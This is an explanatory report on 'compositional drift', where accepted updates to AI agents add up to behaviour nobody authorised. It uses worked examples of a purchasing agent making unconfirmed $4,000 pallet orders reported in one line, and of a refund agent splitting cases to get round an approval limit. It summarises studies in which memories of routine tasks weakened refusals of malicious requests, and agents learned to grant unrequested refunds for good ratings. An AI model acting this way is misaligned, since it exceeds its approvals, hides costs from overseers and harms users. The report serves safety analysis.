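# Compositional drift: how individually reasonable changes to an AI system add up to behaviour no one authorised

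## What is compositional drift?

Compositional drift is a change in an AI system's behaviour that no one approved as a whole, caused by several updates that were each acceptable when made. The term applies mainly to agents, which are language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it) that take actions over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. After agents go into use, developers retrain the models, the businesses that run them rewrite their instructions, users teach them their preferences, and some agents keep notes on past work or edit their own instructions. Even if a reviewer checks every change and finds nothing wrong, the system can end up doing something nobody decided it should do.

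The phrase comes from Krti Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on how to govern agents that keep memory between tasks and can alter themselves. Tallam describes compositional drift as "locally reasonable updates that accumulate into a behavioral trajectory that was never explicitly authorized". Tallam claims that this is the main failure to expect from such agents, rather than abrupt misalignment, in which a system suddenly pursues ends that its makers did not intend. The argument requires only that the stored conditions behind an agent's actions change faster than people can adequately observe them, not that the agent deceives anyone.

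The description of gradual drift is better supported than the claim that it is the main failure. Tallam drew the idea from a small number of systems, including a continuously running personal agent. The paper's experiments test whether a changed behaviour survives after someone restores the agent's original description of itself. They do not compare how often agents fail gradually with how often they fail suddenly. It seems safer to treat the term as naming one kind of failure and leave open how common it is.

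### What can change in an agent, and who changes it

Developers have usually built agents that reset after every task. Such an agent cannot drift through use, because it keeps nothing from one task to the next, and only its developer or its operator (the business that deploys it) can change it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that do not reset. It defines an agent as "always-on" if the agent's behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, whether or not it runs continuously. A safety check on a resetting agent can consider each task separately. If the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for the tools it calls, it is behaving well. That reasoning fails once an old record can shape a new action, or even serve as the permission for it.

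Five parts of an agent matter for what follows.

| Part | What it is | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets | The developer, by retraining; the operator, by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data or rewards); in some systems the agent, by training on its own output |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before every task | The operator or developer; sometimes software that rewrites the prompt after seeing results |
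| Self-description file | A stored text about the agent's character and priorities | The operator; the agent, where it has permission to edit the file |
| Memory | Text or records that the agent keeps from past tasks and reads again later | The agent, often in response to what users say |
| Tools | The programs the agent can call, with their permissions and passwords | The developer or operator; the agent, where it writes or downloads its own tools |

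An update, in this report, is any lasting change to one of these parts, whoever makes it.

Some parts are easier to review than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a system prompt or a self-description file and find every changed word. Memory is readable too, but Tallam points out that reading a stored record does not reveal how strongly it will influence later decisions. Weights are close to opaque, so reviewers find out what a training run did mostly by testing the model afterwards. The parts also affect one another. An edit to the self-description changes what the agent notices, which changes what it stores, and the stored records may later become training data. Ding and colleagues give more everyday examples. A stored preference can silently set a tool's default options, and a routine that an agent saved after one success can run again in a situation it no longer fits.

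*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent's own software updated its instructions. The study tested two methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, that rewrite a shared set of instructions based on earlier tasks. After two batches of questions about databases, both methods had added a requirement to the system prompt that the agent explore the database and verify what it found. A later batch required the agent to ask the user for missing details, but with the new instructions in place, it tended to search for them with its lookup tools instead. The harm came mainly from applying instructions to tasks they did not suit, rather than from several updates combining, so the case only borders on compositional drift. It does show that an agent can learn a sensible rule from its work and, without any human edit, apply it where it is wrong.

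### A worked example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses an AI agent to buy supplies. In January the company tests and approves a version that compares prices across suppliers, asks the office manager to confirm every order, and explains each choice in a short paragraph. This version is the baseline, the fixed point of comparison for later versions.

Four changes follow.

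- In February two deliveries arrive late, and the operations team adds a line to the system prompt: prefer suppliers that deliver the next day.
- In March the manager, who has been confirming orders for printer paper and cotton rolls several times a day, tells the agent to stop asking about small, routine orders.
- In April the company switches on a memory feature, so that the agent remembers which vendors the manager has approved and does not repeat the background check.
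- In May staff complain about long messages, and the operations team cuts the agent's explanations to one line.

The fastest supplier of gloves sells only by the pallet, at about $4,000 each. The manager confirms the first pallet herself in April, and the agent records the order and stores the vendor as approved. When the gloves run low again, the agent retrieves that record, treats a repeat order from an approved vendor as routine, and buys another pallet without asking. By August it is buying two pallets a month. The manager receives a line that reads "Gloves restocked, approved vendor", while the clinics are spending $8,000 a month with one supplier on the agent's decision alone.

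No single change would have produced this. With only the preference for speed, the agent would have chosen the same supplier and asked the manager each time. With only the exemption for small orders, it would have kept buying gloves by the box from the cheapest supplier. The memory feature alone would only have saved a background check. Shortening the explanations did not change what the agent bought, but it removed the paragraph in which the manager would have read "one pallet, $4,000". A more careful agent would have noticed that a pallet is not a small order. But when the manager gave her instruction, the agent bought nearly everything by the box, so she had no reason to define a limit for "small, routine" orders.

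The company has a record of approval for each of the four changes and for the vendor, but no record of anyone deciding that the agent could commit $8,000 a month to one supplier without confirmation. The manager approved a vendor, and the agent came to use that record as approval for purchases. Tallam's distinction between authorising an agent to act and authorising it to become something different applies here. The clinics had rules about which orders needed a signature, but none about how far the agent could change before someone had to look at it again.

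### The three conditions

Whether an update was acceptable depends on what a competent reviewer could have known when it took effect, with the system as it then stood. An update can meet this test even if it later proves harmful, but an obvious mistake fails it even if a tired reviewer approved it. The test is harder to apply when an agent changes its own memory, because often no one reviews the change. An unreviewed change is acceptable if a competent reviewer would have approved it. Many real cases may have to be judged this way. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that the literature focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it or recovering from errors in it.

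The updates must also accumulate. Each has to last beyond the task in which it arose, and the final behaviour has to depend on more than one of them. Sometimes the updates all change behaviour in the same direction, as when a series of edits each makes an agent slightly less cautious. In other cases, such as the glove orders, the updates have an interaction effect, which is an effect that two or more produce together but none produces alone. If one update would have produced the behaviour without the others, it is an ordinary bad update, and a better check of that update would have caught it.

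Behaviour is compositional drift only if no one authorised it, but it can be harmless or even useful. If the clinics' finance director had looked at the August agent and accepted it, the same pallets would have arrived under a company policy. Identical behaviour can therefore be drift in one firm and policy in another. The condition is harder to apply when an operator switches on a memory feature, knowing that the agent will change somehow. One could argue that this amounts to consent in advance, but it is a weak basis for treating any particular outcome as authorised, since the operator had no outcome in mind.

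European law contains a similar test. Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check of a system against the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed, so the legal test is narrower than the condition here. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats behavioural drift that emerges in operation as the hardest case for this definition. An agent's outputs normally vary from run to run, and unless the provider can replay the agent's tool choices and memory updates, it cannot tell this variation from a shift beyond what the assessment covered.

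### How it differs from similar terms

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. The study used single long runs of a simulated stock-trading job, in which emails and news articles put pressure on the agent but nothing changed it permanently. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents mostly hold to their goal under pressure, but often drift when they start from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. If an operator saves such records for later agents to read, goal drift within one task becomes a lasting change to the system and can contribute to compositional drift. State drift, as *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the term, also occurs within one task. The agent's written description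 of its situation departs from the facts even though each step of its reasoning looks valid.

Compositional drift differs from concept drift, an older machine learning term for changes in the world a system operates in. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint probability of inputs *X* and correct answers *y*, so that P<sub>t</sub>(*X*, *y*) ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>(*X*, *y*). For example, a fraud detector that no one has modified loses accuracy when fraudsters change their habits. Compositional drift comes from changes to the system itself and can happen even when the world stays the same.

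In memory poisoning, an attacker intends the result. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes it as attacker-controlled content that enters an agent's memory and that the agent continues to trust.

Emergent misalignment can result from a single bad update. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, some praising Nazi ideology, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

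The closest term is misevolution, which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for cases in which a self-improving agent deviates in unintended ways, with undesirable or harmful results. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent's memory links refunds with good ratings until the agent offers refunds that no one requested. This could also be an example of compositional drift. But misevolution includes cases where nothing accumulates, such as an agent downloading a single insecure tool. It also excludes changes that developers and operators make, such as the line about fast suppliers and the cut to the agent's explanations in the purchasing example. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term for drift through development that looks benign, and distinguishes it from deliberate manipulation.

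### Step review and trajectory review

Most ordinary approval is step review, in which someone proposes an edit and a reviewer asks whether it would make the system better or worse than the version just before it. Trajectory review instead compares the current system with the baseline.

In the purchasing example, all four changes pass step review. The reviewer in May compares two agents that buy the same things and differ in message length. A trajectory review in August would give the same task to the January agent and to the August agent with its memory loaded. If the task involves a clinic that is running out of gloves, the January agent compares prices and asks the manager, while the August agent buys a pallet of gloves. One run is enough to show the difference, although the reviewer would still have to work out which updates caused it.

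Tallam concludes that reviewing isolated edits is not enough, and that operators should record how an agent behaves at the start, compare its later behaviour with that record at intervals, and set alerts on the total deviation. The right interval depends on what is changing, since an agent that rewrites its memory daily can drift far from its baseline before a quarterly review. These comparisons can also miss drift that their test cases don't cover. The August test would have found nothing if it had included only orders for printer paper. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that any behavioural test covers only the current version on a finite set of cases, so a self-modifying system that passes today may no longer respond to correction after its next edit. The paper therefore calls for tests of whether a correction still changes the system's behaviour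 in general, not only in the case it addressed.

The comparison also depends on when the baseline moves. If it never moves, every improvement since January counts as deviation, and reviewers will learn to ignore the alerts. If it moves each time someone accepts an edit, trajectory review turns back into step review. The baseline should move only when a person with the authority to do so has examined and accepted the whole system's current behaviour.

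## How can acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result?

A version of a system that is acceptable compared with the last one may not be acceptable compared with earlier ones, so a series of acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable change. Philosophers call the wider pattern a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes it as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

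In AI systems, this can happen in at least four ways. Small changes can accumulate, each difference can be too small to notice, updates can interact, and a group can approve a series of moves that leaves every member worse off. The calculations below use invented numbers, except where they come from a named study. They show that drift can happen in these ways, but not how far a real system would drift.

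### Accumulation

Suppose a single score summarises how readily an agent acts without asking, and the baseline scores 0. Each update moves the score by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of updates move it by less than 1. Updates in opposite directions partly cancel, so the distance from the baseline grows more slowly than the number of updates. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows by 1 with each update, so the standard deviation of the total after *n* updates is √*n*. After 100 updates, the typical distance from the baseline is 10, even though only about one update in twenty moved the score by more than 2.

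Now suppose the updates also raise the score by 0.2 on average. After *n* updates the average displacement is 0.2*n*, or 20 after 100. This average increase exceeds the noise, √*n*, after 25 updates. Nobody could detect this trend from a single update, because about 42% of updates would still lower the score.

A push like this can arise without anyone wanting it. In the purchasing example, most of the changes were made because someone was annoyed. People rarely complain about a question that prevented a mistake, so edits based on complaints will tend to make the agent ask less.

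Capping the size of each update does little to stop this. Rejecting every update that moves the score by more than 2 in either direction removes about 5% of updates and lowers the average change from 0.2 to about 0.15. After 100 accepted updates, the score has still moved by about 15.

Medical statisticians call a version of this problem "bio-creep". A new drug may only have to be shown to be not much worse than the last approved one, and it then becomes the comparison for the next drug, so approved drugs gradually get worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). An update was acceptable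 if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

Feng and colleagues simulated a series of software updates in which each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching roles at each update. Every version was an acceptable replacement for the one before it. But any two successive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so software that started at 90% on both would be at 77.5% after 20 updates if all were approved. When the simulated approval process compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below where they started. The researchers controlled the decline by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved earlier.

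Comparing each new version only with the first is not enough either, because this keeps a system from falling below its starting point but doesn't protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. Testing only against the original did about as badly as approving everything, presumably because almost any later version could beat the original once the software had improved. Testing against the latest approved version gave the best average performance in this simulation.

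Review errors also accumulate. If each of 20 harmful updates has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Statistical procedures can keep the overall error rate down, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that they work only if the data stay statistically alike over the whole period. Data from an agent whose users and tasks change would not meet that condition.

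**Adding a correcting force.** The picture changes if something pulls the system back toward its baseline. Suppose that a tenth of the current displacement disappears before each new update arrives:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + noise

The noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The variance *v* stops growing when *v* = 0.81*v* + 1, which gives *v* = 5.26 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The spread stays near that level however long the process runs. If the updates also push the score up by 0.2 on average, the score settles around 2, where the tenth of the score removed at each step offsets the average push.

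| Illustration | After 25 updates | After 100 updates | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push, no correction | 0 ± 5 | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 20 |
| Push of 0.2, no correction | 5 ± 5 | 20 ± 10 | 80 ± 20 |
| No push, a tenth corrected each time | 0 ± 2.3 | 0 ± 2.3 | 0 ± 2.3 |
| Push of 0.2, a tenth corrected each time | 1.9 ± 2.3 | 2 ± 2.3 | 2 ± 2.3 |

(Each cell gives the average displacement and its standard deviation.)

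The correction has to pull the system toward the baseline. If reviewers instead cut each update by a tenth, which pulls the system toward its previous version, the spread after 100 updates is 9 rather than 10, and the average displacement with a push is 18 rather than 20.

Some evidence suggests that drift within a single conversation is limited. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared several open models with GPT-4.1, which stood in for behaviour that sticks to the original goal. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is how far one model's probabilities for the next word differ from another's. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while later messages asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence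 fluctuated around a finite level instead of growing with each turn.

Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force. They fitted a line that predicts the change in divergence at each turn from its current level, and found negative slopes, meaning that high values tended to fall. A random walk has a slope of 0, and the formula above has a slope of −0.1. Without reminders of the goal, the slopes in the rewriting task ranged from about −0.96 to −1.43. But the slope would also be −1 if each turn's divergence were independent of the previous turn's. The data may therefore show that little divergence accumulated, rather than that something pulled it back.

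Reminders of the goal reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%. Results in the rewriting task were mixed, and one model's estimated long-run divergence rose slightly with reminders.

This result is not good evidence about lasting updates, because the study covered a few models and short conversations, and the original goal stayed in the text that the model was reading. An update can rewrite the goal itself. The system may then contain nothing that restores its original behaviour, and any correction has to come from someone who kept a copy of the baseline.

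### Differences too small to notice

A reviewer who rejects every noticeable change for the worse can still approve a long decline if each step is too small to notice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption in theories of choice that indifference is transitive, on the grounds that people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences. Without that assumption, someone can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C.

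*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes an example with 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. Someone who prefers one cube to five will be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour, but not between the first cup and the last.

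A semiorder is a ranking that allows for this. In a semiorder over a finite set of options, one can give each option *x* a value *u*(*x*) and fix a threshold δ, such that a person prefers *x* to *y* exactly when

*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ

A person is indifferent between two values that differ by δ or less. A chain of *k* steps, each no larger than δ, can therefore cover a distance of up to *k*δ without any single step being noticeable.

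Tests of AI systems also have thresholds, because they use a limited number of cases. Suppose a company tracks its agent's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent declines, by testing each version on a fresh sample of 500 requests. At a refusal rate near 90%, two samples have to differ by almost 4 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If each update lowers the true rate by one point, a comparison with the previous version will at first show a significant fall only about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% if nothing had changed. After 20 updates the rate is 70%, and a single comparison with the original version would show the fall beyond reasonable doubt.

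The coffee drinker has no reason to move from cup to cup, but *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) adds a reward for each step. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) discusses a version in which a woman called Alice wears a machine that passes an electric current through her body. A dial sets the current from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back. Quinn supposes that she cannot feel any difference between neighbouring notches, so at each notch she has a good reason to go on. At notch 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

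Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If notch 0 feels painless, and every notch feels the same as the one before, then notch 1,000 must feel painless too. So at least one turn of the dial must change how Alice feels, even if only slightly. They suggest that she think of each notch as a set of probabilities. At notch 10 she might feel no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time, and at notch 11 the figures might be 81% and 19%. Two neighbouring notches can differ in the full series even if they seem identical when she switches back and forth between them.

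I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, though it rescues the step reviewer only in principle.

A sensitive enough test would detect some of the steps, but a reviewer may still decide that a small drawback does not matter.

Voorhoeve and Binmore consider this possibility in a revised puzzle, where Alice knows that some turns hurt slightly more and takes the money anyway. They explain her choice as similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein described. When two options are nearly equal in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the small difference and choose based on the clear one. Tversky used this habit to lead experimental subjects into circular choices. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

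The same shortcut could mislead someone reviewing an agent. Suppose three versions have these scores:

| Version | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 |
| February | 3 | 4 |
| March | 2 | 6 |

A reviewer who ignores a one-point difference in caution will choose the February version over the January version because it is faster, and March over February for the same reason. But the January and March versions differ by two points in caution, which is too much to ignore. If the reviewer puts caution ahead of speed in that comparison, they will prefer January to March.

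Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend that Alice compare each notch with a distant baseline instead of with its neighbours. She could ask how much money she would need at notch 0 to be as well off as at another notch. If notch 11 is worth $60,000 to her on this scale, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid notch 749, then notch 11 is better. Because every notch gets a number, the resulting order cannot be circular. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) argues, however, that it can be rational to have intransitive preferences and to act on them. Even on that view, a series of defensible choices can lead her to a result she regrets.

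### Interaction between updates

In both routes so far, each step carries a small part of the harm. When updates interact, each one can be harmless on its own. For example, a shop's customer-service agent needs a person's approval for every refund. One team lets it pay refunds of up to $50 per case without approval. Another team, which wants tidier records, tells it to open a separate case for each item in a complaint. When a customer complains about an order of ten items at $40 each, the agent can now refund the full $400 without approval.

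| Updates in force | What the agent does | Refunded without approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Opens one case for $400 and asks | $0 | Pass |
| $50 limit only | Opens one case for $400 and asks | $0 | Pass |
| Separate cases only | Opens ten cases for $40 and asks about each | $0 | Pass |
| Both | Opens ten cases for $40 and pays them all | $400 | Fail |

The interaction effect is the result with both updates, minus the results with each one alone, plus the result with neither. Here that is $400 − $0 − $0 + $0 = $400, so the whole effect comes from the combination. OpenAI suspected a similar interaction in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users.

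A careful reviewer might spot the problem with the refunds. Such problems get harder to spot as the number of updates grows, because 20 updates contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing *n* updates one at a time takes *n* tests, but if each update can be on or off, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. That is 1,024 for ten updates and more than a million for 20.

These numbers can exaggerate the difficulty. A company that runs one version at a time and adds 20 updates in order deploys only 20 new versions, and a thorough test of each complete version could catch an interaction as soon as it appears. The full number of combinations matters more when many are in use at once because customers have different settings, tools and memories. It also matters when a company wants to know in advance which updates it can safely switch on together.

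Even with a single version in use, a test can be run too early. The purchasing agent's memory was empty when the feature was added, so in a test that day the agent would still have asked about pallets of gloves.

Measuring how much has changed does not solve this either. Tallam proposes calculating total drift as a weighted sum of how far each of five layers, such as memory and self-description, has moved from its starting state. This is a reasonable way to record the extent of change, but the sum has no term for how changes interact. Two one-line edits to the refund agent would give a small total, whatever their combined effect. Tallam separately defines observable drift as the distance between what overseers could see at the start and what they can see now. What they see can include behaviour, so this measure could reveal the refunds if someone looked at a complaint about several items.

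### Approval by a group

Companies often spread approval over several people, but majority voting does not guarantee that they will check one another. Suppose three departments control two settings of a sales assistant: how strongly it recommends products and how long its answers are. On both scales, 0 is the industry norm. Legal wants the norm on both, or (0, 0). Sales wants strong recommendations and answers of normal length, or (10, 0). Support wants normal recommendations and long answers, or (0, 10). Given two combinations of settings, each department prefers the one closer to its own ideal.

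The assistant starts at (3, 3), and the departments vote on three changes in turn.

| Setting | Who votes for the change | Distance from legal's ideal | From sales' ideal | From support's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Start | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (6, 6) | Sales and support | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| (6, −5) | Legal and sales | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| (−5, −5) | Legal and support | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

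Every change wins two votes to one. At the end, the assistant recommends products less, and gives shorter answers, than any department wants. All three departments are further from their ideal than at the start, so they would all vote for the first setting over the last.

Richard McKelvey, a political scientist, proved a general version of this in 1976. In his theorem, voters decide by majority between two options at a time, where the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions and each voter prefers points closer to a personal ideal. If every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, then a series of majority votes can lead from any point A to any point B, whether or not a majority would choose B over A directly. The example meets this condition because the three departments' ideals form a triangle, so from any setting, some pair of departments would gain by moving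 to another.

McKelvey's theorem depends on the departments disagreeing about more than one setting. If they disagreed about only one, and each liked a value less the further it was from its ideal, the middle department's ideal would defeat every alternative and voting could settle there. The theorem also assumes that people vote on each pair as it comes, without considering later votes.

Most importantly, the theorem proves only that a path exists, and an ordinary series of proposals may not follow it. I chose the three changes above to produce a bad ending, and the last two are large jumps that would attract attention. Norman Schofield gave conditions in 1978 for continuous paths, on which the steps can be small, and Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs. But someone or something still has to put the right options forward in the right order. McKelvey's result is therefore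 a better reason not to rely on a record of majority approvals than to expect committees to drift this way often. If every change had needed all three votes, the series above would have stopped at the first one.

### What decides how far a real system drifts

None of these routes makes a bad ending inevitable, contrary to some slippery-slope arguments. How likely a system is to drift far depends on whether its updates push consistently in the same direction, whether anything corrects it toward the baseline, and whether its updates interact.

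A consistent push matters more than the size of individual updates, but it takes many updates to detect. If updates raise a score by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 100 of them before the average step is two standard errors above zero. By then the score has typically moved by 20. Statistical alarms that track a running total can help, but checking where the updates come from is often easier. A push is likely if they all respond to the same kind of complaint or all aim to raise the same rating.

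A correcting force has to be strong enough for the push it opposes. In the simple model, the score's average displacement settles at the push divided by the fraction of the displacement that each correction removes. If each correction removes a tenth, a push of 0.2 produces an average displacement of 2. If each removes a hundredth, the average reaches 20, although that takes several hundred updates. Correction also works only on behaviour that someone measures, so regularly restoring an agent's politeness does not correct drift in how much the agent spends.

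Both of these estimates can fail when updates interact, because they add up the effects of the updates as if each were separate. Nothing was pushing the refund agent toward unapproved payments, and a reviewer who checked it before the last update would have found nothing to correct. That update took its unapproved payments from $0 to $400 in one step. In such cases it helps to know which updates affect the same permission, record or instruction, because those combinations are the most worth testing together.

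## How does drift build up in an agent's memory?

An agent with a lasting memory changes itself every time it stores something. An operator may edit a system prompt a few times a year, while the agent may write hundreds of records in a week without anyone reading them. These records affect how the agent handles later tasks, and therefore what it stores next, so a small error can reinforce itself.

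### The memory loop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the basic process. The model's weights stay fixed. After each task, the agent condenses what it did and the feedback it received into a short record, and adds the record to its memory *M*. When a new task *x* arrives, it retrieves a relevant part of the memory, *M*(*x*), and the model reads both together:

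*y* = π([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

Here π is the model and *y* is its output. The same model can therefore respond differently to the same request once *M* has changed.

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent works this way.

1. The agent acts. A customer complains about a scratched kettle, and the agent refunds it although the return period ended last week.
2. It receives feedback. The customer gives five stars, a rating that reflects the customer's satisfaction but not the shop's loss.
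3. It stores a record: damaged item, refund, five stars. The record is accurate but leaves out the return period.
4. It consolidates, which means rewriting many stored records into a shorter summary or lesson. It merges the kettle with two legitimate refunds and writes that refunds resolve complaints quickly.
5. It retrieves. When another customer writes about a late parcel, the agent's search returns this lesson because the message is also a complaint.
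6. It acts again. It offers a refund that the customer did not ask for, gets another five stars, and stores the case as further support for the lesson.

An error can enter at any of these steps, but the feedback largely determines which errors persist. Shao and colleagues describe self-improvement as a function that takes the agent's current state, actions and feedback and returns its next state. Designers choose this function to maximise total utility, which they usually measure by task performance. Nothing in this loop preserves the agent's caution unless the feedback rewards it.

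Accurate records can also cause drift if the agent keeps some kinds more often than others. Suppose it starts with ten records, one of a refund and nine of other solutions, and offers a refund with a probability equal to the share of refunds in its memory. It stores only cases with good ratings. Every refund earns one, but only half of the other solutions do. Ignoring chance variation, refunds make up half of the memory after about 220 complaints, and their share keeps rising. If the agent had stored every case, the expected share would have stayed at 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

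### Ordinary work can weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent can become less safe by remembering routine work. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and gave it 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Over three rounds, the agent drew general strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware.

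The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Its attack success rate, the share of requests that got the unsafe result, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success.

This is a large change for an agent that had only been fixing bugs, but the experiment does not show what caused it. The strategies made the prompt longer and more like a programming exercise, and either change might have weakened the refusals.

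Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two kinds of memory. One held reusable routines collected in advance and then stayed fixed, while the other gained lessons after every task. The agents built up their memories from harmless tasks only, on copies of websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful requests.

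With the fixed memory, the attack success rate rose for every model on all three safety tests, but the size of the increase varied widely. GPT-4o's rate went from 37% to 50% on a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, while a small Qwen model's went only from 56.6% to 58.4% on a broader test of web agents.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts were responsible by removing the retrieved memories and expanding the system instructions to the same length. The table shows some results for the growing memory.

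| Model and test | Attack success before | With memories of harmless tasks | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, browser | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

The control is imperfect because the added text included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. Claude's household result is weak evidence of this. Still, the longer instructions changed most rates by only a few points, so the content of the memories seems to explain most of the increase.

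In one of the household requests, the user asks the agent to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The agent's memory supplies three lessons: concentrate on the objects the task needs, find an object before using it, and don't worry about unnecessary steps if the main task succeeds. A reviewer would have little reason to reject any of these, but they only cover how to finish a task and give no guidance on when to refuse one. Zhao and colleagues call this an execution bias.

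They also had annotators examine cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o in the browser, general routines for completing tasks accounted for half of the cases. Another 45% involved actions that are harmless in most situations but dangerous in some, such as lighting a fire in a house.

The remaining cases have a less worrying explanation. Sometimes the memory had taught the agent to format its plan correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This explained 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. So part of the increase in unsafe behaviour came from greater competence, and these agents may have been no more cautious before they had the memory.

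The effect grew with the number of memories the agent read at once. In the household, agents that retrieved seven or nine records did consistently worse than agents that retrieved one or three. Each record was harmless, so this is close to a pure case of compositional drift.

Real users also make harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues ran a version in which the agents stored experience from 50 harmful tasks as well. Attack success kept rising when the agents' memories showed them carrying out such tasks, but rose much less when the memories showed refusals, even if some completed harmful tasks were mixed in. Stored refusals can thus limit drift, but they also made the agents refuse too much and complete fewer harmless tasks.

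### Shortcuts that earn good ratings

An agent can also learn a habit that pleases users but harms the business or the users themselves. Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. The seven models tested gave unsafe responses about 72% of the time on average, compared with zero when they had no memory. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

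Shao and colleagues wrote these 40 memories by hand, so the test shows that models will follow misleading records, but not how often agents accumulate such records by themselves.

Shao and colleagues studied that question in a simulation of one model and one scenario. They ran a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to good ratings.

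The simulation shows that an agent can acquire the habit without anyone writing it into the memory. It is weaker evidence about whether the change was as sudden as it looks. An agent that mishandled one request in 20 would still pass a set of ten requests about 60% of the time, so a small decline before round 60 could have gone unnoticed.

### Gradual, sudden and early changes

Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in their agents. In the household, they measured attack success after every 20 tasks. It rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and it did not return to its original level for any model.

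Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent on web tasks for more than 800 steps, and its attack success rate rose from about 52% to a little over 55%. They describe this as continued decline, but a three-point rise on a 657-case test is hard to distinguish from chance, and a plateau fits the result nearly as well.

More gradual declines appear when agents retrain their own weights, as Shao and colleagues found, and when they keep rewriting their memories.

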